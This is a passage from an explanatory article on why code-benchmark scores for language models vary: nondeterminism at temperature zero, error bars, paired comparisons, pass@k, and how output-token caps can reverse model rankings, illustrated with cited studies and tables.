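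Even with a fixed order of operations, results can differ between GPUs or software versions, because each may use a different fixed order. Higher precision helps more, because it shrinks the rounding errors. Across Yuan and colleagues' 12 configurations, more than 90% of the outputs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a mathematics benchmark diverged in BF16, but only 2.2% in FP32. Running entirely in FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

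### What happens with hosted models

An evaluator who uses a model through a company's API can't apply any of these remedies, because the provider chooses the kernels and hides the batch. Researchers noticed the resulting variation before they understood it. For *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023), Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues sent each of 829 coding problems to ChatGPT's API five times and compared what the five programs did when run.

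The researchers counted the problems where no test produced the same output from all five programs. At a temperature of 1, these made up 47.56% of HumanEval, 51.00% of APPS and 75.76% of CodeContests, the last two being collections of competition and interview-style problems. At temperature zero, the shares were lower but still substantial, at 18.29%, 27.40% and 43.64%. Only 21.1% of the 76 code-generation papers the researchers reviewed had taken such variation into account.

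They also found that when they asked for five programs in a single request at temperature zero, the programs for CodeContests were practically identical, while five separate requests gave different ones. We would expect this if the differences come from conditions on the server, since the five programs from one request probably ran under the same conditions.

Ouyang and colleagues list the mixture-of-experts design among several suspected causes. Such a model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If an expert can accept only a limited number of tokens per batch, other users' tokens may fill its places and change how the model processes the same prompt. Rounding could also change which experts the router picks when their scores are close, just as it changes which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. But Thinking Machines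 Lab got 1,000 identical texts from Qwen3-235B, which is also a mixture-of-experts model, so this design does not by itself make output vary.

Providers can cause larger changes. They may update the model behind an unchanged name, which is why Ouyang and colleagues requested dated versions such as `gpt-4-0613`. They may also run copies of one model in different number formats. Du and colleagues point out that one server can use BF16 and another FP16 because of a software default. Across the six models they tested, this switch alone changed between 49% and 100% of greedy outputs. A user whose requests reach both servers would see outputs that seem to vary at random.

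Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) report the most detailed measurements of hosted models in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They gave five models eight multiple-choice tasks, with and without worked examples in the prompt, and ran each combination ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs.

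They also report a much larger gap, of up to about 70 points, between "best possible" and "worst possible" accuracy. The best possible accuracy counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst possible accuracy counts it only if all ten did. No run had either score. Suppose a test has two questions, and half the runs get only the first right while the other half get only the second. Every run scores 50%, but the best possible accuracy is 100% and the worst possible is zero. The gap is the share of questions a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so adding more runs can widen it but not narrow it.

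Two further measures, both total agreement rates, do not depend on correctness. TARa@10 is the share of questions on which all ten runs gave the same answer, and TARr@10 is the share on which all ten gave exactly the same text. These are the results for college mathematics, the least stable task, with worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Best possible | Median run | Worst possible | Same answer (TARa@10) | Same text (TARr@10) |
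|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39% | 38% | 34% | 89% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 69% | 44% | 50% | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 85% | 54.5% | 22% | 25% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% | 22.5% | 4% | 22% | 0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 75% | 31.5% | 3% | 7% | 0% |

Answers to easier tasks varied much less. On a test of logical deduction, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of the questions, although the full text of its responses matched on only 36.8%. Longer responses also tended to agree less often across runs, as the rounding explanation predicts.

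Atil and colleagues could not tell why the hosted models varied, and Mixtral's variation is large enough that something besides rounding may have been involved. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic. The title of the workshop version, *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (Atıl, Aykent and colleagues, 2025), accordingly limits the finding to hosted models. All five models are now old and none of the tasks involves writing code, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in a current code benchmark.

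Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, measure this variation as a hosted model's background temperature, which is the temperature at which a perfectly stable system would vary as much as the hosted model does at zero. To estimate it for GPT-4.1-nano, they sent the model 200 questions 100 times each at temperature zero, with answers limited to 32 tokens, and recorded how often the most common answer to each question appeared. They then ran two small models locally at many temperatures to find the closest match for each. The best matches were at 0.05 for one model and 0.10 for the other, so they report the average, 0.075.

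The same procedure with only 30 questions gave 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 Mini and zero for Claude Sonnet 4. The zero is weak evidence that Claude is deterministic, and Anthropic has stated that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs. The Feynman experiment would also have found no variation with a 32-token limit, because its outputs first diverged at token 103. The twofold difference between the two local models is another reason to treat the estimates as rough. The idea is still useful for code evaluation, because a hosted model set to temperature zero may behave more like one sampling at a very low temperature.

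### When a different text changes the score

Many changes in a model's output don't affect its benchmark score. Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HumanEval in both BF16 and FP16, and the two outputs were identical on only 26.2% of the tasks. But the test results matched on 97.6%, so they differed on about four of the 164 tasks. Even if all four had changed in the same direction, pass@1 would have moved by only 2.4 points.

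Changes in individual results can also cancel out in the total. On 100 mathematics problems, the same model got nine right only in BF16 and ten right only in FP16, so 19 results changed but the total only went from 27% to 28%. This run did not use the model's chat template, and the low accuracy may have made its answers less stable. Only 2% of results changed with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which performed better and used a proper template. A stable total is enough for ranking models, but it can mislead an evaluator who wants to know which tasks a model fails, for example which vulnerabilities it tends to introduce.

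Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on code scores directly. The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy under greedy decoding on the easy LiveCodeBench problems across their 12 configurations. The first two models are reasoning models.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.67 | 1.28 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2.31 | 1.92 | 0.29 |
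| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Yuan and colleagues' most quoted figure, a variation of up to 9%, comes from a mathematics benchmark, the 2024 AIME competition. It has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers, at 3.3 points each, change the score a lot. For code, the variation is small compared with the gap between a weak and a strong model, but large enough to reverse a lead of one or two points. Yuan and colleagues recommend using FP32 when reporting a single greedy run. Otherwise, they advise sampling several times and reporting the average with an error bar.

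Coding agents are more exposed to this variation than models that write one function, because an agent makes many requests and each depends on the earlier ones. If a changed token leads the agent to open a different file first, it may never find the bug. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each set-up on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for an agent to fix. Scores varied substantially between runs even at temperature zero, and according to the paper, a gain of three percentage points in a single run could be pure chance. Some of the variation may come from the test environment rather than the model, since commands can time out or finish in a different order.

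Evaluators do not always handle this variation well. *Lita* (2025), which presents a simple coding agent, acknowledges that results on SWE-bench Verified remain uncertain at temperature zero and then reports the highest score from four runs. If two agents are equally good on average, this method will tend to give the higher published score to the one whose results vary more.

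## How much a single run can tell

Even without any variation between runs, a benchmark score would only estimate how well a model writes code, because another 164 short Python problems like those in HumanEval would give a somewhat different score.

A score is uncertain because of which tasks are in the benchmark, which answer the model happens to sample for each task, and the system variation that remains at temperature zero. Greedy decoding removes the uncertainty from sampling but not from the choice of tasks.

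The choice of tasks doesn't always matter. A company with 164 tasks of its own may only want to know how a model does on those. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the score on a fixed set of tasks benchmark accuracy, and the expected score over a wider population of similar tasks generalized accuracy. Most readers of a leaderboard want generalized accuracy, since few of them need HumanEval's particular functions.

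### The variance of a score

Suppose a model passes task i with probability p_i, and an evaluator samples K programs for each of N tasks. A single program scores 1 or 0, with a variance of p_i(1 − p_i), and averaging K independent programs divides that variance by K. The probabilities also differ from task to task, so a new set of tasks would change the score even if the evaluator knew every p_i exactly. Adding these two parts, and dividing by N because the score is an average over N independent tasks, gives

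Var(score) = (1/N) [Var(p_i) + E(p_i(1 − p_i))/K]

where E is the average over tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same result, and later work on error bars for language models builds on that paper.

For example, a model that always passes 60% of HumanEval's 164 tasks and passes each of the other 40% half the time would have a mean score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. The task part of the variance is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, and the sampling part is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. With one program per task, the variance of the score is 0.16/164. The standard error is the square root of that, 3.1 points, so the 95% interval extends 6.1 points (1.96 standard errors) either way.

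| Programs per task (K) | 95% interval, these 164 tasks only | 95% interval, similar tasks in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.8 points | ±6.1 points |
| 10 | ±1.5 points | ±4.0 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±3.7 points |

Sampling ten programs per task removes most of the uncertainty about a model's accuracy on those tasks, but much less of the uncertainty about its accuracy on tasks in general. Adding new tasks would help more. An evaluator who generates 1,640 programs gets an interval of 4.0 points from ten programs on each of 164 tasks, and 1.9 points from one program on each of 1,640 tasks. However, someone has to write the extra tasks and their tests.

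With one program per task, the two parts of the variance always add up to m(1 − m), where m is the mean score. Readers can therefore put an error bar on a published single-run score if they know the number of tasks. For example, a score of 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3.5 points.

### What temperature zero does to the error bar

Greedy decoding makes every p_i either 0 or 1, apart from system variation. If the model in the example passes half of its uncertain tasks under greedy decoding, it again scores 80%. The sampling part of the variance falls to zero, but the task part rises from 0.06 to 0.16, so the interval is still 6.1 points either way. The evaluator could have reduced that to 4.0 points by generating more programs with sampling, but more runs don't help with greedy decoding.

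Miller advises evaluators to lower the temperature only if they want to study the model at that temperature. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true/false questions with a single token, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Moving from a temperature of 1 to greedy decoding triples the part of the variance that comes from the choice of questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

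*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found the same trade-off in real results from CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code. In comparisons between models, sampling contributed more of the uncertainty at a temperature of 0.8 and the choice of tasks contributed more at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

For one-token answers, Miller recommends scoring the probability of the correct token instead of generating an answer. In the earlier vulnerability-detection example, this would yield 55% for Model A and 77% for Model B from one request per task, with no sampling noise. The method requires access to token probabilities, and it doesn't work when the model reasons before answering or writes a whole program.

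### Why repeated greedy runs do not help

Repeating a greedy evaluation adds little precision, because the runs mostly produce the same 164 programs. If ten runs each score 80%, the correct interval is still 6.1 points either way. Treating the 1,640 results as independent would shrink it to 1.9 points. Sampled results can't be treated as independent either, and the correct interval for ten sampled programs per task is 4.0 points either way.

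Repeated greedy runs measure system variation. If rounding differences made four of the 164 tasks pass or fail at random with equal probability, and the rest never changed, the score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. An evaluator who reported this figure as the error bar would miss nearly all of the uncertainty about how the model does on other tasks.

In Wang's example, Model A gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and Model B gets 52, and each model gives the same answers on every run. B still isn't reliably better, because the number of questions that a 50% model gets right on a random set of 100 has a standard deviation of five.

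Error bars can also be too narrow when tasks are related, for example when a benchmark includes the same problem in several programming languages. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions tending to pass or fail together. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.62 points and the ordinary one was 0.86. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one.

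Such mistakes seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a 2026 study by Messing found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that calculates paired and clustered error bars, and describes all the library's methods as decades old.

### How much coding scores vary between runs

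*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* tested three models on SWE-bench Verified with two agent programs and two temperatures, running each set-up ten times for a total of 60,000 attempts. Each set-up's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. The standard deviation was never smaller at temperature zero than at the temperature the model's developers recommend.

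Using one of the agent programs at temperature 1, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding agents, averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points between runs. By the variance formula, the average of ten such runs is accurate to within about 0.6 points for these 500 tasks. For similar tasks in general, ten runs reduce the margin of error only from about 4.1 points with one run to 3.6.

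The paper also calculates how many runs an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the 5% significance level. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes about nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point gain and 36 to detect a one-point gain. These numbers apply only to the score on the same 500 tasks, and an agent that is reliably better on those could be no better on other tasks.

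Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task in more depth. They ran six pairings of an agent and a model 52 times each under fixed settings. In each run, the agent had to improve code that trains a classifier to predict late flights. The score was the classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one.

The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, while the averages of all six pairings lay within 0.0095 of each other. In comparisons based on three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Separating the agents reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A larger model from the same family was clearly better on average but still lost 28% of single-run comparisons with the smaller one. One or two attempts at a task are therefore weak evidence of which agent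 is better at it, and the study can't show how the pairings would rank on other tasks.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Models tend to find the same tasks hard. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually difficult tasks, both models' scores fall and the difference between them changes much less. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting the results task by task. The variance of the difference is

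Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov, is larger the more the two models succeed and fail on the same tasks.

Suppose Model A passes 131 of HumanEval's tasks in one run and Model B passes 123, a lead of 4.9 points. If the evaluator treats the scores as unrelated, the interval on the difference is plus or minus 9.0 points, so the lead could easily be chance. Now suppose the per-task results show that A alone passed ten tasks, B alone passed two, and the models agreed on the other 152. The paired interval is plus or minus 4.1 points, which is smaller than the lead. A sign test gives a probability of about 4% that 12 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as ten to two.

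Pairing removes the variation in task difficulty that the models share, but not the sampling noise, because each model's programs are sampled independently. Averaging the scores of several programs per task reduces that noise, so the two methods work best together. Wang estimates the smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level for typical models scoring about 50% on HumanEval.

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
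|---|---|
| Separate scores, one program per task | 11 points |
| Separate scores, many programs per task | 8 points |
| Paired, one program per task | 8 points |
| Paired, many programs per task | 2–4 points |

An evaluator who uses greedy decoding can pair two models' results by task but gains almost nothing from averaging repeated runs, so the smallest significant difference stays near eight points for typical pairs of models. For very similar models, such as two versions of one model, a smaller difference can be significant because the models disagree on fewer tasks.

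A paired comparison requires published results for each task. Wang asks leaderboards to release them, ideally with several answers per question. Miller suggests that papers also report the score differences between models, the standard errors of those differences, and the correlations between the models' scores.

Comparing many models also makes false positives more likely. Six models form 15 pairs, so even if all six were equally good, an average of 0.75 pairs would look significantly different at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired and clustered methods to test all the models together.

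Evaluators can also estimate in advance whether a benchmark is large enough. Miller's formula for the number of tasks is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the variance of the difference in pass probability between the models, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the models' average sampling variances. The two z values sum to about 2.8 for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. If ω² is 1/9 and there is no sampling noise, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 tasks. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

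HumanEval is far smaller, with 164 tasks. If we use Miller's illustrative values of 1/9 for ω² and 1/6 for each sampling variance, the smallest difference we can reliably detect is 14.6 points with one program per task and 8.3 points with ten.

### Why pass@k needs sampling

The estimator for pass@k, 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), also depends on independent samples. If three of ten sampled programs are correct, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain no correct program, so the pass@2 estimate is 24/45, or 53%.

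A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 51% here, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. For example, if a model passes a task half the time, its true pass@2 is 75%. An evaluator who samples two programs will find none correct 25% of the time, one correct 50% of the time and two correct 25% of the time. The unbiased estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100% in these cases, which averages 75%. The simpler formula gives 0%, 75% and 100%, which averages 62.5%, because it in effect allows the evaluator to pick the same program twice.

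With greedy decoding, the programs for each task are normally all the same, so pass@100 equals pass@1.

The opposite measure, written pass^k, is the probability that all k programs pass. In the example with ten programs, three of the 45 pairs contain two correct ones, so pass^2 is 7%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that DeepSWE-preview, run with the agent program used in its training, solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks per attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, reports that scores fall by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3.

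Agents can produce different results from run to run even with greedy decoding, because small system differences can change the course of a long run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the largest gain from allowing five attempts instead of one was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 at temperature zero. But evaluators can't rely on this variation, since it depends on the server and may disappear on a deterministic one.

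### Changing the question

Repeated runs of one prompt, even with sampling, can miss failures that a small change to the prompt would expose. In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson asked Llama-3.1-405B for a function that counts the submatrices of a matrix that contain exactly 107 integers. All five of its programs were correct, but when the researchers changed 107 to 111, all five new programs were wrong, including one that counted only the non-zero entries.

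Honarvar and colleagues' benchmark, Turbulence, has 60 question templates with 100 versions of each. The versions differ only in specific values, so they should be about equally hard. A program has to pass a fixed set of tests and match a reference solution on random inputs. They tested 22 instruction-tuned models five times at their default temperature and five times at zero, which produced 1,320,000 responses.

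Each template received three scores: the share of all responses that were correct, the share of questions answered correctly at least once in five responses, and the share answered correctly all five times. Setting temperature to zero had a negligible or small effect on overall accuracy for every model. For most models, the share of questions answered correctly at least once fell slightly. The share answered correctly all five times changed most clearly, rising by a medium-sized amount for seven models, including Codestral and Llama-3.1-70B.

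That gain does not mean the models became better at the tasks. If a model passes a question 80% of the time, five independent samples will all pass only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If its greedy program passes, five greedy runs will nearly always pass, because they repeat the same program.

The small effects on accuracy may also partly reflect the choice of statistical test. Honarvar and colleagues compared the temperatures with the Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two sets of 60 template scores as unrelated. A test that paired the scores by template could have detected smaller differences.

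They also sorted the templates by how each model did on the 100 versions. The table shows how many templates fell in each group for three of the stronger models.

| Model and temperature | Always correct | Every version solved at least once, but not always | Some versions never solved | No correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, default | 8 | 29 | 21 | 2 |
| GPT-4, zero | 25 | 7 | 25 | 3 |
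| GPT-4o, default | 13 | 26 | 19 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, zero | 26 | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, default | 7 | 28 | 22 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, zero | 27 | 0 | 28 | 5 |

At temperature zero, far more templates were always correct, but slightly more templates also had versions that the model never solved. Honarvar and colleagues present these counts as an illustration, not a statistical comparison. They recommend temperature zero where stable behaviour matters, but, as with vulnerability detection, that stability applies only to identical prompts. At temperature zero, each of these three models solved some versions and never solved others on 21 to 28 of the 60 templates. If a benchmark included only one version of each of those templates, whether a model passed would depend on which value the benchmark's author chose.

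## How an output-token cap changes the score

A cap affects only the responses that reach it. If all of a model's responses are shorter than 2,048 tokens, raising the cap from 2,048 to 100,000 leaves the score unchanged. But a low cap can greatly reduce the score of a model that writes long reasoning or explanations. In one mathematics test, a low cap halved a model's score.

### Why evaluators limit output

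The cap limits how much an evaluation can cost. Claude Opus 5 costs $25 per million output tokens and can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response, according to Anthropic's migration guide for the model. The output from one run of HumanEval's 164 tasks could therefore cost up to $525 at the highest cap, but no more than $8.40 at a cap of 2,048 tokens. These are worst cases, because the evaluator pays only for the tokens the model generates.

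Generating a token also takes far more energy than reading one. In *Green AI*, Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026) measured the energy that 25 open models used to complete code. On RepoBench, where a model reads thousands of tokens of a software project and predicts the next line, they estimate that each generated token took as much energy as about 121 input tokens.

Evaluators who run models on their own GPUs also have to fit the responses into memory. The model stores intermediate results for every token so far, so longer responses leave room for fewer requests at once. Hasan, Waseem and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation*, used GPUs with 24 GB of memory and cut the batch size from ten to five on memory-intensive tasks to avoid running out. A cap limits memory use, and it also stops a model that has started to repeat itself and might otherwise never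 finish.

Evaluators cannot avoid an output cap entirely. In *GVS5H*, a study of how models solve hard programming problems, Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) note that the providers of Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models allow at most 128,000 tokens per response. For a model on the evaluator's own hardware, the limit is the context window, which the prompt and the response share. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, has a window of 262,144 tokens. Gao and colleagues also sent requests for five models through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosting companies, and some of these companies cut responses off before the requested cap.

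### How they choose the number

One way to choose a cap is to measure the reference solutions. For McEval, a benchmark in which models fill in missing code, Alizadeh and colleagues found that the longest reference solution had 1,227 tokens in Python, 1,274 in Java and 1,017 in Rust, so they set the cap at 1,300 for all three. For RepoBench they kept the original study's cap of 128 tokens, which is plenty for a single line.

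Hasan and colleagues tested 20 small base models with the BigCode Evaluation Harness, an open-source program that runs many coding benchmarks. They limited generation to 512 tokens for most tasks and 2,048 for tasks that needed more context, including some program-repair tasks. An evaluator who copies one of these limits needs to check whether it covers the prompt as well as the response. If it does, a 300-token prompt under a 512-token limit leaves only 212 tokens for the program.

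The length of a reference solution is a reasonable guide for setting the cap for a base model that writes only code and stops at the end of the function, but a poor one for an instruction-tuned model, because the reference lacks the introduction, explanation and usage examples that such a model may add. Under the cap of 1,300, a model that reproduced the longest Java solution exactly would have 26 tokens left, or about 20 words. A longer introduction would push the end of the program past the cap. Most reference solutions are shorter and leave more room, so the cap would affect few tasks for a model that explains briefly and many for a model that explains at length.

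Response length also varies a lot between models on the same tasks. Alizadeh and colleagues' energy figures imply that responses to McEval's Python tasks averaged just over 100 tokens for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and about 700 for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B.

For a reasoning model, the reference length is almost no help in choosing a cap, because the thinking can be many times longer than the program. It is better to look at the model's own responses. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, capped output at about 16,000 tokens when training three small models to reason, because fewer than 10% of responses exceeded that length at the start of training. An evaluator can similarly run a small pilot with a generous cap and count how many responses would exceed a lower one.

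According to Anthropic's guide, the API does not pass the output-token cap to the model, so the model can't adapt to it. A separate setting, the task budget, shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens, but this budget is advisory and the hard cap still applies. The guide recommends starting with a cap of at least 64,000 tokens for the two highest effort settings, which make the model think more.

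### What a cut does to a program

Suppose the task is to count the vowels in a text, and the model is writing this correct solution:

```python
def count_vowels(text):
    total = 0
    for c in text:
        if c in "aeiou":
            total += 1
    return total
```

The effect of a cut depends on where it falls.

| Where the response stops | Result |
|---|---|
| `if c in "aei` | Python cannot parse the unfinished string, so every test fails |
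| `total += 1` | The code runs, but the function returns nothing, so every test fails |
| `return total` | The function is complete and passes |
| Partway through an explanation after the code | The function passes if the harness can extract it |

If the token cap cuts off a Java program just before its last closing brace, the whole program fails because it will not compile. Python functions have no closing brace, so they are complete once their last line is.

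Two models that write equally long responses can lose very different amounts of measured accuracy under the same cap, depending on whether the program or the explanation comes first. The cap removes the program when a model explains its approach first, but only part of the explanation when the program comes first.

Whether a complete function in an incomplete response passes depends on the extractor. Suppose the model finishes `count_vowels` and the cap falls in the middle of a usage example in the same code block. The block has no closing fence, so an extractor that looks for a pair of fences finds no code. An extractor that accepts an open block finds the function but also the broken line after it, and Python rejects the whole file. The program passes only if the extractor also drops the incomplete line.

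*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from mathematics. Qwen3-8B correctly solved an AIME problem whose answer was 117, then kept checking its work until it reached the cap of 8,192 tokens. Near the end it wrote that 51 + 67 − 1 = 117, but the cap cut it off as it repeated the result, leaving "answer is 11". The extractor found no valid answer and marked the response wrong. A rule that takes the last number in the text would have returned 11, which is also wrong.

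If a reasoning model reaches the cap while it is still thinking, there is no answer to extract. Gao and colleagues' harness then searches the unfinished thinking for code, which can recover a complete program that the model had drafted and was still checking. This requires visible thinking, which Claude Opus 5's API leaves out of the response by default. An open model could therefore get credit for a draft program when a hosted model with hidden thinking would get none for the same draft.

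### Separating finished and cut responses

A simple formula separates the effect of the cap from the quality of the answers. If b is the cap, then

accuracy(b) = F(b) a_c + (1 − F(b)) a_t

Here F(b) is the share of responses that finish within b tokens, a_c is the accuracy of the finished responses, and a_t is the accuracy of those the cap cut off. The truncation rate is 1 − F(b). The formula is always true because it averages over the two groups, and it shows what an evaluator has to measure.

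In code evaluation, the accuracy on truncated responses, a_t, is often close to zero because an unfinished program normally fails. If a_t is zero, the score can't exceed F(b), the share of responses that finish within the cap b. For example, if the cap cuts off 30% of a model's responses and none of those contain a usable program, the model can score at most 70%.

In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to Qwen3-8B, which can either think before answering or answer directly. They tested both modes with greedy decoding and the same token cap on all 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics rather than code.

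| Cap | Direct answers finished | Direct answers correct | Thinking responses finished | Thinking responses correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 88.8% | 87.5% | 1.4% | 18.0% |
| 512 | 99.7% | 93.1% | 37.4% | 56.9% |

With thinking and a cap of 512 tokens, the model was right in 99.0% of the responses it finished and 31.8% of those it didn't. The formula gives 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9%, as in the table. Almost all the errors were in unfinished responses, so the two scores alone don't show that thinking makes the model worse at arithmetic. The thinking mode caught up with the direct mode at a cap of 2,048, where it used 744 tokens on average and the direct mode used 153.

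The 31.8% is high for unfinished responses because the extractor did not require a final answer. If there was none, it searched for other signs of an answer and, failing that, took the last number in the text, which is sometimes correct on a school mathematics problem. Programs have no equivalent fallback, so the same truncation rate would probably lower the score more on a coding benchmark.

Setting the two modes' scores equal shows how many responses have to finish before thinking pays off. With the values at 512 tokens, the thinking mode would match the direct mode's 93.1% if

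F = (93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8) = 0.91

so about 91% of the thinking responses would have to finish. This is only a rough guide, because a_c and a_t also change with the cap. At 256 tokens, for instance, every finished thinking response was correct, but only about 17% of the unfinished ones were.

The cap at which thinking catches up also depends on the task. On five sets of reasoning problems outside mathematics, Nie and colleagues found that it was between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens overall, but around 512 for evaluating true/false expressions and above 2,048 for questions about cause and effect. A small pilot can give a fair estimate of this cap. Using random samples of 50 GSM8K problems, Nie and colleagues predicted full-benchmark accuracy at different caps with a typical error of about 3.5 points.

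Nie and colleagues also conclude that the loss grows with model size, but a change in how long models think between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 is a more likely explanation. With thinking on and a cap of 512 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B scored 18.4%, compared with 56.9% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3.5-9B, which is hardly larger than Qwen3-8B, scored even lower, at 15.5%.

Separate limits for the thinking and the answer can reduce the loss. If the thinking reaches its limit, the system sends the unfinished thinking back to the model with a request for a direct answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this method scored 74.0% with 4,096 tokens for thinking, compared with 71.0% when thinking and answer shared a cap of 4,096. The method uses extra tokens and an extra step, so its score measures the combined system rather than the model's ordinary responses.

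### How a cap can reverse a ranking

Suppose a coding benchmark has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. Model A answers directly in a few hundred tokens and passes 54 easy tasks and 16 hard ones, a score of 70%. Model B generates reasoning before answering, using about 1,500 tokens on an easy task and 6,000 on a hard one. When the token cap is high enough for it to finish, it passes 57 easy tasks and 28 hard ones, a score of 85%.

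| Cap | Model A | Model B | Model B, finished responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 70% | 57% | 95% |
| 8,192 | 70% | 85% | 85% |

When both models are capped at 2,048 tokens, Model B finishes all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones. It scores 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 0 = 57%, 13 points behind Model A. When the same two models are capped at 8,192, Model B leads by 15 points.

Hard tasks tend to need more thinking and are more likely to reach the cap, so leaving out the responses that the cap cut off removes mostly hard tasks. This would give Model B a score of 95%, ten points more than it gets with enough tokens to finish.

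Comparing the models only on the 60 tasks that both finished leaves out the hard tasks, where they differ most. Model A passes 90% of the 60 tasks and Model B passes 95%, so the models look nearly equal.

Gao and colleagues' results show the same bias in real code evaluations. They gave six models each of the 100 most recent hard problems in LiveCodeBench five times, with a cap of 128,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows each model's score if the evaluator leaves out the responses that contained no code.

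| Model | Average output tokens per problem | Responses that reached the cap, out of 500 | Responses with no code | pass@1 | pass@1, responses with code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 2,700 | 0 | 0 | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3,300 | 0 | 0 | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12,000 | 3 | 9 | 90.4% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28,600 | 11 | 10 | 88.4% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 57,800 | 51 | 20 | 84.2% | 87.7% |
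| Qwen3.8-27B | 74,200 | 150 | 35 | 66.8% | 71.8% |

Qwen3.8-27B is behind GPT-5.6-Luna on the full results but ahead of it when responses without code are excluded. Both averages are uncertain by about five points, so neither order is reliable. Still, 71.8% overstates Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy, since the model scored only 70.0% with almost twice as many tokens. The cap also doesn't explain every response without code, since six of Claude Fable 5's nine were safety refusals.

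The table also shows that the same cap can affect models very differently. On average, Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 27 times as many tokens per problem as GPT-5.6-Terra. A cap of 16,000 tokens would leave GPT-5.6-Terra plenty of room on a typical problem, but it would probably cut off more than half of Qwen3.8-27B's responses.

### What happens when evaluators change the cap

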